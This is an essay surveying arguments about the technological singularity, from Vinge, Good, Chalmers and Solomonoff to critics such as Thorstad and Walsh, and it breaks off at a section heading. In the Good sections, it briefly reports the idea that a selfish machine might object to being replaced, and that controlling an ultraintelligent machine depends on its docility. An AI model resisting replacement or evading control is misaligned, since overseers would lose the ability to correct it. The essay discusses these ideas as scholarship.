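# The technological singularity: what it claims about self-improvement, and whether improvement would end

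## What a technological singularity is, and three ways improvement could end

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which technological progress becomes so fast or so far-reaching that human affairs as we know them could not continue. In the best-known version, machines cause it by becoming better than people at designing machines. In other versions, people cause it by altering their own minds, or technology as a whole speeds up without any particular group driving it. All of these versions depend on something improving, which raises the question of whether the improvement would ever end, and in what sense.

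The phrase "technological singularity" goes back to *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician, who had died the year before. Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it made in how people live. This progress seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs as we know them could not go on. Ulam gave the idea one sentence and did not make clear which of them had used the word "singularity". Just before that sentence, he recorded another of von Neumann's worries, that people might stop valuing abstract science and turn to entirely different things.

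In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. For example, 1/x has no value at zero, and its magnitude grows without limit as x approaches zero. Borrowing the word for technology has caused a lot of confusion, because it suggests that anyone who predicts a technological singularity must be predicting that something will become infinite.

### Nine meanings of one word

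Hardly anyone predicts that. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, a survey he wrote at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, counted nine meanings of the term and complained that many writers mix them. Four of the nine can stay in the background here:

- technology that speeds up the making of better technology;
- the arrival of superintelligence, meaning a system that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly all intellectual work;
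- a shift to a new form of organisation, of the kind that occurred when single cells gave rise to bodies;
- a crisis that growing complexity brings on.

The other five need more explanation, since they carry different implications about whether improvement ends.

*Accelerating change* means technological growth at an exponential rate or faster, with the economy and society changing alongside it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the idea's best-known advocate. Such growth could happen without any new kind of mind appearing.

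An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level, an idea that the statistician I. J. Good put forward in 1965. It would happen through recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI helps to produce better AI, which in turn is better at producing the next. Each round has to pass on the ability to improve. A better program for designing computer chips may well help to design the chips its own successor will run on, whereas a faster car doesn't help to design the next car. The improved system can be a separate machine, as long as the line of improvement continues. The rise doesn't have to go on forever, and it would still count as an intelligence explosion if it levelled off far above human intelligence.

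A *prediction horizon* is a point beyond which people cannot predict the future from what they now know, either because change has become too fast or because minds greater than theirs are making the decisions. Unlike the two meanings above, it is defined by what forecasters can know, not directly by the speed of change.

Another meaning of "singularity" is the *inflexion point*. Here technology follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment in the middle when progress stops accelerating and begins to slow. Sandberg gives a reason why knowledge might follow such a curve. If the universe holds only a finite number of useful facts, each discovery leaves fewer to find, and the remaining ones get harder to reach. D. J. LePoire fitted curves of this type to the history of physics and got a midpoint of 1925, which would put the singularity in physics about a century ago, though the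 fit is doubtful. Under this definition, a singularity could pass without anyone noticing an explosion.

*Infinite progress* is the literal reading, in which the rate of progress goes to infinity within a finite time. Sandberg says that few people, if any, find this plausible. He names one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler, who proposed that a collapsing universe would reach a state of infinite information at its final moment. Minds in that universe would still never experience an end, because they would have unlimited subjective time within the finite time remaining.

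Sandberg thinks the literature falls into three main groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and the intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky divides it in much the same way, according to the discussion site LessWrong, which assigns the three schools to Kurzweil, the writer Vernor Vinge and Good, respectively. The schools make different claims, and these can conflict. A forecaster who extends a trend line through 2045, the year Kurzweil expects the singularity, and describes what follows is predicting what a believer in the prediction horizon thinks nobody can predict. Some writers have given up on the word "singularity". Nick Bostrom, in *Past developments and present capabilities*, the opening chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, sets aside the "miscellaneous notions" it is used for.

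### Vinge's wall across the future

The idea of a prediction horizon comes mostly from Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, people would only get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

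Vinge saw four ways of getting there. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network might do the same, together with its users. The connection between a person and a computer might become so close that the person could reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect. The first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates on the steady progress of hardware over the previous few decades. An acquaintance had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying "within thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come before 2005, and about four years remain until the end of his range.

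Vinge suspected that one of these routes, joining people and computers, would be much easier than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. He called this route intelligence amplification. He had hoped it would also be safer, but by the end of the essay he was no longer sure. One of his reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create a rather sinister elite. He also did not think governments could stop the process, even if all of them feared it, because each advance in automation brings such a military, economic or even artistic advantage that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first.

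Vinge argued that progress would speed up greatly because machines could test ideas faster than people can. Natural selection tests a change in an animal in the real world, by whether the animal lives or dies. Humans can simulate the results of an action in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge thought that machines running such simulations faster still would be as far ahead of people as people are of animals. They could use this advantage to create yet more intelligent machines, in less time than the previous round took.

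Vinge described the limit on prediction as an "opaque wall across the future" and said that science-fiction writers had run into it first. They had once been free to set galactic empires millions of years in the future, but now even an interplanetary one seemed to belong to a period they could not imagine. The claim rests on a distinction between two types of superhuman mind. A *weakly* superhuman mind is a human-like mind running faster, while a *strongly* superhuman one is better in kind. To illustrate the difference, Vinge asks the reader to imagine speeding up a dog's mind. Even a thousand years of a dog's life, however quickly they passed, would probably not add up to one human insight. If people stand to strongly superhuman minds as dogs stand to people, then thinking longer and harder will not help them predict what such minds will do. LessWrong's simpler version of the premise is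 that a forecaster must be at least as intelligent as the agent whose behaviour he forecasts.

As stated, that claim is too strong. A weak chess player cannot predict a grandmaster's moves, since that would take a grandmaster's skill, but he can predict with great confidence who will win. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's essay from thirteen people in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* and opened the discussion to anyone. Hal Finney (1998) joined it and granted that people might be like ants compared with the minds of the future, but he pointed out that ants can predict some of what humans do.

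Physics is a firmer basis for prediction than the comparison with ants. Sandberg notes that a civilization spreading through space cannot outrun light, so the volume it can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Between the hundredth and two-hundredth years of expansion, that maximum volume becomes eight times larger, while a quantity that doubled every ten years would become 1,024 times larger. Any growth that needs matter and space must therefore eventually slow, however intelligent the civilization is. Information storage is also limited, though the limit is very high. A system with a mass of one kilogram and a radius of one metre can hold at most on the order of 10<sup>43</sup> bits.

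In *Singularity*, his reply to the commenters, Vinge (1998) gave ground, or at least stated his claim more modestly. He held only that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past, and that this left the shape of the later world entirely open. He then ranked the possibilities. The first was a very sudden takeoff (the start of runaway growth) among large numbers of small connected systems. The second was no singularity at all, because programmers would never learn to manage complexity. Ranking scenarios implies that the future is at least a little predictable, though Vinge admitted that he had no business speculating but liked doing it.

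Whether there is a horizon beyond which we cannot predict is a separate question from whether improvement stops. A horizon depends on where the observer stands, and progress beyond it might continue, level off or collapse without changing the view from here. We can also predict confidently from the speed of light that some kinds of growth must slow, yet have no idea what life would be like by then. In Vinge's essay, the "end of progress" belongs to the future in which the singularity never happens. In that future, design work is too complex to automate, hardware stops improving, nothing ever "wakes up", and people probably look back on the period as a golden age.

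### Three curves

Whether improvement stops depends on the shape of its growth curve, and most of the argument concerns three shapes. Suppose that some measure of technology stands at 1 today and is growing by 1% a year, compounded continuously. In *exponential growth*, the rate stays at 1%. In *growth that saturates*, the measure cannot pass a ceiling, here set at 10, and the percentage rate falls as the measure approaches it. In *growth towards a vertical asymptote*, the percentage rate rises in proportion to the level, from 1% a year at level 1 to 2% at level 2 and 10% at level 10.

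| Year | Exponential | Saturating, ceiling at 10 | Towards an asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| 90 | 2.46 | 2.32 | 10.0 |
| 99 | 2.69 | 2.50 | 100 |
| 200 | 7.39 | 5.06 | no value |
| 500 | 148 | 9.66 | no value |

The right-hand column has no value from year 100 onwards because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The quantity takes 50 years to reach 2, another 25 to reach 4 and another 12½ to reach 8. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a single century, and the curve rises above every finite level as it approaches year 100. The curve has a vertical asymptote there, which is what "singularity" means in the mathematical sense. The exponential curve has no singularity. It doubles about every 69 years for as long as the growth lasts, so no year on it is special.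 The saturating curve gains more each year than the year before until about year 198, when it passes 5, half its ceiling, and its yearly gains start to shrink.

For the first ten years the three columns agree to within 1%. Close agreement is more or less inevitable, because the curves start at the same level with the same slope, and what separates them takes effect only as the level changes. In those years the ceiling is still far off, and the feedback that produces the asymptote has had little effect. Someone whose measurements were off by two or three per cent could not tell from those years which curve they were on, and could fit whichever one they favoured.

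Theodore Modis and Ray Kurzweil drew different conclusions from the same data. Modis collected turning points in the history of life and technology and found that an S-shaped curve fitted them best, with the present about halfway up. Kurzweil, as Sandberg recounts, plotted the data again and concluded that the rate of fundamental change was doubling every decade. Several authors reported that world population followed a curve with a vertical asymptote, and a 1960 paper in *Science* put the date of doomsday in its title, Friday, 13 November 2026. Population has not fitted that curve since 1970.

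A growth model with an asymptote can still be useful. Sandberg compares such models with Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which also give infinity at some points. Physicists take these points as a sign that the theory has reached the edge of its range, and they go on using it elsewhere. Similarly, a growth model can describe the present well but fail near the asymptote, where something the modeller left out, such as a shortage of resources, dominates. The asymptote does not show how fast things would be moving by then.

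### What it would mean for improvement to end

"The end of improvement" can mean that humans no longer contribute to it. Good called the first machine to surpass people at all intellectual work the last invention that people need ever make. Improvement itself would continue, as it has in chess programs since they surpassed the best human players, and Good expected it to speed up.

Improvement can also end by *reaching a ceiling*. The saturating curve never quite reaches its ceiling, but by year 500 less than 4% of the original distance remains, which is an end for most purposes. The speed of light limits everyone, but better engineers might get past the complexity that stops those in Vinge's future without a singularity. A ceiling may also limit only some kinds of growth. Sandberg remarks that even if knowledge saturates, other forms of value might continue to grow.

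Or it can mean that *nothing remains that is worth improving*, because further improvement would serve no purpose. Engineers could build a kitchen clock that kept time to a billionth of a second, but no cook would be better off. A civilization might conceivably reach that point with everything it owned, and with its own nature, while still far below any physical limit. This is not quite what von Neumann feared, which was that curiosity about science might cease. People can lose interest in things that are still well worth doing, and an observer might find it hard to tell which had happened.

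Vinge doubted that a person could live with an end to growth. He wrote that a mind that stayed at the same capacity would, after a few thousand years, resemble a repeating tape loop more than a person. To avoid this, it would have to keep growing, but it might then feel little kinship with whoever it had once been. If he is right, an immortal mind that reached a limit would lose something, even if nothing in its surroundings got worse. Whether it would ever reach one depends on how the improvement worked and what limited it. The proposals, from Good's machine onwards, differ greatly on both, so each has to be examined separately to see which of these endings it implies, if any.

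## Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only three sentences for the argument that made the paper famous. Most of the rest is about how brains and machines might represent meaning. Laid out line by line, the argument runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
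2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

### What a single step proves

In the third line, "better" has to mean better than the machine that does the designing. Suppose a group of engineers has built the best machine it can, and this machine is a better designer than the group. The machine's best design will then be better than the group's best design, which is the machine itself. So the machine can design a better machine than itself, provided that one is possible and that it surpasses the engineers in the quality of its designs, not just in how quickly it reaches them.

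Another problem is that Good's definition compares the machine with any single person, whereas computers come from large teams that draw on generations of published work. A machine could outdo every individual engineer and still be less capable than all of them working together. Running many copies of it might make up the difference, but the hardware would cost money.

If all of this goes well, the result is one better machine. An explosion requires the step to repeat, with each machine a better *designer* than the last. The gains must not shrink too quickly, and the rounds of improvement must not take longer and longer. Good assumed all these conditions when he wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he did not argue for them.

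In an earlier and more playful essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how an intelligence explosion might start. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the money, engineers could then build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby, and a small percentage more would buy a baby Newton or better. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was constructed and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. In his later paper, he was more cautious, writing that the first ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not be built in the twentieth century.

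Good also recognized that a machine able to build a better one might not want to, since a selfish machine could object to being replaced. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He also considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. Machines might prove extremely useful for looking things up and translating, but uninspired by the standards of gifted people. In that case, he wrote, the main hope of explosive progress would lie in specially bred men and women. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed, and added that if one did, it might last only until the bred geniuses worked on the problem.

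Good used "explosive" to mean far faster than any science had moved before. He thought the step from human-level intelligence to far beyond it was short. The British computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said it was pointless to build a machine as intelligent as a man, since the usual method of producing human brains was easier. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably make it ultraintelligent at double the cost. He gave no evidence for this figure. It rests on the same intuition as the examples of the lizard and the baby, that the hard part of making a mind comes early and the rest is mostly a matter of size.

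### The last invention

In his third sentence, Good calls the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Writers who quote it often put a full stop there, as the computer scientist Toby Walsh does in an essay against the singularity. The full sentence, quoted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

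The word "need" in the first half leaves open that people could keep inventing things for pleasure, as they keep playing chess, though nothing would depend on their inventions. Good expected improvement to continue without people, with ultraintelligent machines designing all the later ones on principles he did not try to guess.

Good's claim that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make holds only if the machine is docile. Otherwise, people need at least one more invention, a way of controlling the machine, and must develop it without the machine's help. Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction. His solution is circular, because he relies on the machine to explain how to keep it under control, but it will give honest advice only if it is already docile. The advice might keep a cooperative machine cooperative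 or help with its successors, but it cannot produce the first cooperative machine. Good nevertheless opens his paper by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

### Chalmers's three levels

Forty-five years later, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that its steps could be examined separately. He defined *AI* as a system with human-level intelligence, *AI+* as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and *AI++* as one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI will lead to AI+ soon after, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after that. By "before long" he meant within centuries, so the argument does not depend on a precise date. Each premise holds only if nothing, such as a war or a ban,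 prevents intelligent systems from using their abilities.

Chalmers supposed that people would get from AI to AI+ by creating AI with a method they could extend. Ordinary reproduction isn't such a method, because parents produce minds as intelligent as their own, but having more children doesn't teach them to produce a more intelligent kind. He thought a computer program could be extended because its makers can refine it or give it more resources.

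Chalmers based the step from AI+ to AI++ on what he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers, the thesis implies that it is also at least 10% better at designing. It can therefore build a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and the successor can do the same. With enough repetitions, this process reaches any given level of intelligence, unless something outside the argument prevents it.

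Chalmers sorted the possible obstacles into three classes:

- *Structural obstacles* lie in the range of possible minds. There may be no minds much better than ours, or no route to them by small steps, or each step may bring less than the one before.
- *Correlation obstacles* arise if the ability that keeps growing is not linked to the abilities people care about. A line of machines might become ever better at designing machines of its own type while learning nothing about medicine or physics.
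- *Manifestation obstacles* prevent machines from using an ability they have. Good's selfish machine, unwilling to build its replacement, belongs here, and so does a shortage of materials.

Chalmers thought the most promising way to resist his conclusion was to deny the proportionality thesis. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, which answered 26 contributions to a symposium on his article, he was mildly disappointed that none of them had concentrated on the thesis.

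Good's own argument for the thesis was short. He thought a 10% gain would probably lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, making the next gain well over 10%. He cited Alan Turing as evidence, writing that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad finds two faults with this example. First, it considers only the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. Chalmers needs returns to stay high through many rounds of improvement, and high returns at the start of a field don't show that they will. Second, the example conflates intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but could not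 have designed a computer, which suggests that the two don't rise together. Thorstad's criticism seems right, but it leaves the thesis unsupported rather than refuted.

### Gains that repeat and gains that shrink

The table shows how much depends on the thesis. A line of machines starts at level 1, and the first gain is 10%. Each gain is a percentage of the level already reached. In the second column, every later gain is also 10%. In the third, each gain is 10% divided by the number of the round: 10%, 5%, 3⅓%, 2½%. In the last, each gain is half the one before: 10%, 5%, 2½%, 1¼%.

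| Rounds | 10% each time | First gain divided by the round number | Half the previous gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.25 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 × 10<sup>41</sup> | 2.10 | 1.21 |

If each gain is half the last, a system can keep improving forever without exceeding about 1.214 times its starting level. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh uses a similar series, in which each change is half the last and the total never exceeds double the starting level. He thinks AI usually follows this pattern, with easy progress early on and great difficulty afterwards, and he attributes the overconfidence of the field's founders to it.

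In *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) answered Walsh point by point. He noted, correctly, that diminishing returns do not by themselves imply a ceiling, because shrinking gains can still add up without limit. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ and so on eventually passes every number, although its terms shrink toward zero. But the third column follows exactly this pattern, and its growth is too slow to call an explosion. The level takes about 620 rounds to double and about six billion to grow tenfold. Yampolskiy also suggested, more usefully for his side, that a system that becomes more intelligent may get better at finding large improvements, in which case the gains might not shrink at all.

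The table counts rounds but doesn't show how long each one takes. At a week per round, 1,000 rounds would take just under twenty years, while at a decade per round they would take 10,000 years. Equations of runaway growth describe what can happen if the rounds keep getting shorter.

Only evidence can show which of the columns is closest to the truth. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argued that the whole dispute depends on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking ability a mind gains by using its existing ability to build bigger or faster brains or find better ways to think. Part of his evidence came from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it should have if each further gain in intelligence had required vastly more search than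 the last.

The fossil evidence is weaker support than it looks. Cleverness may have been more useful to apes that already had tools and some language, so natural selection may have favored it more strongly over time. Intelligence could then have increased at a steady pace even as improvements became harder to find. The cleverer apes also didn't use their intelligence to design their descendants. The fossils are evidence only of how hard improvements were for a blind process to find. A mind that looked for them deliberately might do much better, or it might turn out to understand itself less well than it had hoped.

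### Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth

Thorstad grants several points for the sake of argument, including that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may come close to the human level of it. He disputes the claim that machine intelligence will accelerate until it is several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) beyond ours. A thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years at 2% a year, and twenty years even if intelligence doubled every two years. Because few things grow like that for long, he thinks the claim starts out improbable and its defenders need to give strong evidence for it.

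It is fair to ask for evidence, but Thorstad disputes a stronger claim than Good made. Good claimed only that machines would leave people far behind and that science would move faster than it ever had. Thorstad says that falling research productivity may be no severe threat to research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. Walsh, writing in 2016, expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and denied only that runaway growth in intelligence would follow. Much of this debate is therefore between people who agree that machines could surpass us but disagree about how much further they would improve.

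**Ideas get harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, so that catches become less frequent. Between the 1950s and the 2000s, the number of new drugs that the American regulator approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from over forty to less than one. Computer chips are the case closest to AI. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but they had to spend more to do it, because the productivity of their research fell by a factor of eighteen from 1971 to 2014. Machines might be better at keeping up with a large literature, but Thorstad argues that they would still face the problem, because each discovery leaves fewer ideas to find, whoever does the research.

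Advocates of an intelligence explosion mostly accept that research productivity falls, and Thorstad acknowledges that several of them build this into their models. They can do so because the number of researchers also grows in an explosion. If each doubling of ability takes 1½ times as much research as the one before, but also doubles the research that machines do in a year, then each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. The doublings take longer and longer only if each requires more than twice as much research as the one before.

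The history of chips falls well short of that threshold. Research effort rose eighteenfold over the 21 or 22 doublings in those years, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. If every doubling of transistors had also doubled the amount of research done, progress would have accelerated even though each doubling needed more research. But people did the research, and their number doesn't double when chips improve. The example therefore counts against the singularity hypothesis only in combination with another of Thorstad's objections, that better hardware makes machines only a little more intelligent.

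**More computing power adds little intelligence.** This objection concerns what produces intelligence, not how valuable intelligence is. Transistor counts on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Thorstad observes that if intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which few people believe. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the modelling of underground oil. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved linearly. Exponential growth in intelligence would therefore require computing power to grow much faster than exponentially.

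Whether growth looks linear or exponential depends on the units. Walsh, a skeptic of the singularity, points out that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about ten times as much, and one rated 800 points above can expect about a hundred times as much. A program whose rating rises steadily is therefore improving its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Thorstad would presumably answer that odds at chess aren't intelligence, and he invites his opponents to name a measure of intelligence that does grow exponentially. But then his straight lines don't measure intelligence either. Good's argument depends on how well a machine can design its successor, and neither chess ratings nor weather forecasts come close to measuring that.

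The objection also covers only hardware, and new methods could make a machine more intelligent too. Yampolskiy thinks that buying more memory hardly counts as self-improvement, because it doesn't make the system any better at improving itself. He thinks the larger steps would have to come from new algorithms. Thorstad doubts that algorithms have much room left to improve, given how long people have worked on search and neural networks, but he offers this as a possibility and doesn't try to show it.

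Bottlenecks limit how much a process can speed up, because it can go no faster than its slowest part allows. Suppose a round of improvement takes 100 days, and machines can speed up all but ten of them, perhaps because those ten are spent building a factory or waiting for an experiment. Even if the other 90 days shrink to nothing, the round still takes ten days, so the process becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad expects similar obstacles in mining, power supply and the construction of chip plants. He accepts that people may well speed these up, but thinks they are unlikely to do so by a factor of thousands overnight.

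The arithmetic is right, but it limits only how fast ability grows, not how far. With rounds of ten days and a gain of 10% in each, ability would still grow more than thirtyfold in a year. Such a bottleneck would rule out an explosion over a weekend, but not one over several years. To stop improvement altogether, the bottleneck would have to get slower as the machines improved, for instance because each generation needed a much larger factory than the last. That may be true of hardware, but it is less obvious for software, which can change without new construction, although testing a new idea also takes computing time.

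Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, and Thorstad takes the slowing of chip progress as a sign that any fast-growing technology will eventually slow down. Yampolskiy accepts that physical limits exist but replies that they may be too far off to have a noticeable effect. He also suggests, much less persuasively, that the constants of physics might change over time. How far off the limits are is a question for physics, and it matters more to where an explosion would end than to whether one could begin.

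Walsh adds a mathematical limit. In many problems, the work doubles with each added item, so a machine that becomes a thousand times faster can handle only ten more items. Other problems have no general method of solution, however intelligent the machine. Yampolskiy replies that a machine can be superintelligent without solving these, since there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. His reply defends the claim that machines could far surpass us, but it doesn't guarantee that designing a better mind is one of the problems that greater intelligence can solve.

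Walsh considers this last doubt among the strongest. He says that people who expect a singularity confuse being good at a task with being able to improve one's own ability at it. Speech recognition systems had become much better at their task, but people had made all the improvements to the learning methods behind them. Humans, he adds, also find it far easier to get better at a particular job than to get better at learning. Yampolskiy replies that a machine that surpasses people in every field must, by definition, surpass them in AI research. That is true, but it does not establish whether anybody will build such a machine, and Yampolskiy admits that this is probably the best of Walsh's arguments. Walsh's evidence is now dated, however, because AI systems have since begun to help with the research that produces their successors.

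### Whether building an equal is enough

Chalmers's remark about parents and children raises a more general problem. If people can build a machine as intelligent as themselves, then by assumption that machine can do the same, and so can the machines it builds. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, points out that nothing in this chain implies that any member can build something better than itself, so the chain might continue forever without any increase in intelligence.

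J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, estimated that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same program would run a thousand times faster on hardware of the same price. It could read a book in a second and produce a person's lifetime of intellectual work in a couple of weeks. In Vinge's terms, it would be only weakly superhuman, because it would be faster than a human mind but not better in kind. Hall therefore set speed aside and asked whether there is a level of ability from which a mind can improve itself without limit. He called this level *universality*, after the universal computer, a machine that can run any program if it has enough time and memory.

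A fair amount of evidence suggests that no such level exists. Chimpanzees learn all their lives but will never create even a chimpanzee-level AI. People learn rapidly in childhood and then level off, and nobody has observed runaway self-improvement in a person. The programs AM and Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat wrote to discover new concepts and new rules of thumb, came closer than most, but their progress stalled too. Hall also gives a theoretical reason. To learn quickly from few examples, a mind has to favour some kinds of explanation over others, and the more strongly it does so, the more things it will never discover.

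Hall argues that evolution faced the same problem as Lenat's programs, because each structure it builds leaves it with a bigger space to search. It should have got stuck at single cells, but it went on to produce animals, so some way around the problem exists even if nobody has fully understood it. Humans and chimpanzees have almost the same genes but very different histories, which makes Hall suspect that our ancestors crossed a threshold.

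Hall finds the argument from science most compelling. Individual scientists forget things, grow set in their ways and die. The scientific community replaces them, and over the centuries it has abandoned one basic picture of the world after another, including some that come naturally to everyone. Hall sees no limit to what it can learn. Since anyone who could build a human-level machine could build a community of them, he concludes that universality is possible and that science is an example of it.

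His conclusion goes further than his evidence supports. Science may have a limit it hasn't yet reached, and Thorstad's figures suggest that its steady progress has required increasing effort. More importantly, science has accumulated knowledge without making the people who produce it much more intelligent. Walsh notes that intelligence test scores rose only slowly over the past century. Good assumed that a community able to redesign its own members would do better, but the history of science contains no such community.

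Walsh sees no reason why the human level should be a tipping point for self-improvement, given how often science has found that we are less special than we thought. Yampolskiy replies by citing the Church–Turing thesis, by which a person with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly what a universal computer can. But that equivalence assumes unlimited time, so it is little evidence that anyone would find the design of a better mind in a practical amount of time. Yampolskiy himself gives the counterexample that people have long had access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, and still don't understand how it gives rise to their intelligence.

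Hall drew two consequences from universality. First, if human minds have it, machines may be faster and hold more, but they will never grasp anything that we could not learn in time, so Vinge's comparison of people to dogs would be wrong. Second, he thought that starting the process would take a community of machines as able as research scientists, because an average mind probably falls just short of the necessary level. He expected any takeoff to be slower for that reason, and also because he thought the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. His guess about programmers has turned out badly, but his point about communities has lasted better because it corrects a weakness in Good's definition. To surpass its designers, a system must outdo all of them working together, and such a system may resemble a research institute more than a single machine.

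## Solomonoff's infinity point and the mathematics of runaway growth

Good did not say how long a round of improvement would take. If rounds shorten quickly enough, infinitely many improvements can fit into a few years. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning, reached this result twenty years after Good's paper, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He called the date at which his equations gave an infinite value the "infinity point", though he did not expect anything to become infinite.

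### Computers that design faster computers

The best-known version of the argument is simpler than Solomonoff's own. Suppose that engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and that computers as capable as the engineers then take over the work. The machines need two years for their first doubling. They then run twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one year, and the third doubling takes six months. The full series, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, adds up to four years. After ten doublings the machines are 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and the infinitely many remaining doublings take about a day and a half in total.

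Yudkowsky put the argument in roughly this form in 1996. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter quotes it as "Solomonoff's law". In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), he considers it the most compelling argument for a singularity, although he thinks the laws of physics probably rule out a literal infinity. He also argues that the machines themselves would not notice an explosion. By their own clocks, every doubling takes two years, so they experience ordinary exponential growth that never ends, much as time never runs out for the inhabitants of Tipler's collapsing universe. Only people outside see all of it happen within four years, and Hutter expects them to lose track of events well before then.

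Solomonoff's own model was slower, and it included money. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years thanks to a community of computer scientists, whose initial size he set at 1. Two rules then drive the model:

- The community grows as people buy machines that can do a scientist's work. Its growth per year equals the yearly spending, *R*, multiplied by the computing power that a dollar buys.
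- The computing power that a dollar buys rises at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community.

A larger community therefore makes computers cheaper more quickly, which makes the community larger still. If *R* is 1, a year's spending at the initial prices would buy machines equal to the whole human community, and the model reaches infinity in a little over four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending, it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth, about 21½. A hundredfold cut in spending makes the wait less than five times as long because computers keep getting cheaper.

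Solomonoff guessed that in 1985 the hardware for one human brain would cost ten million dollars. He allowed 10,000 such machines for the whole community, at a total cost of 100 billion dollars. Forty years of falling prices would reduce that total to 100 million, so the model would start in about 2025. With spending of ten million dollars a year, the infinity point would follow about eleven years later.

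Solomonoff remarked that infinity was "a bit high" and settled for growth of at least a hundredfold over those eleven years. He compared this to a century of discoveries, from relativity to lasers, arriving in a single year. He wrote that such infinities usually mean the equations break down nearby. He thought the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. Until then, the fall in cost had depended on a series of radically new technologies, first vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits. He had only a faith, based on past performance, that technologies nobody had yet discovered would continue the trend.

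Hanson (1996) briefly objected to Yudkowsky's version in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, an email to a mailing list for futurists. He pointed out that computer power is not the same as smartness, and asked for a more detailed argument that computer power would double every two years of the machines' own time.

The request was reasonable, but the argument holds even if each doubling takes considerably more research than the last. In the history of chips that Thorstad cites, each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. If machine researchers faced the same rise, and each doubling still made them twice as fast, their rounds would take 2 years, 1.14 years, 0.65 years and so on, for a total of about 4.65 years instead of four. Hanson's point about smartness is harder to answer, because a machine that thinks faster may still be unable to think of some things.

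### How little speed-up is enough

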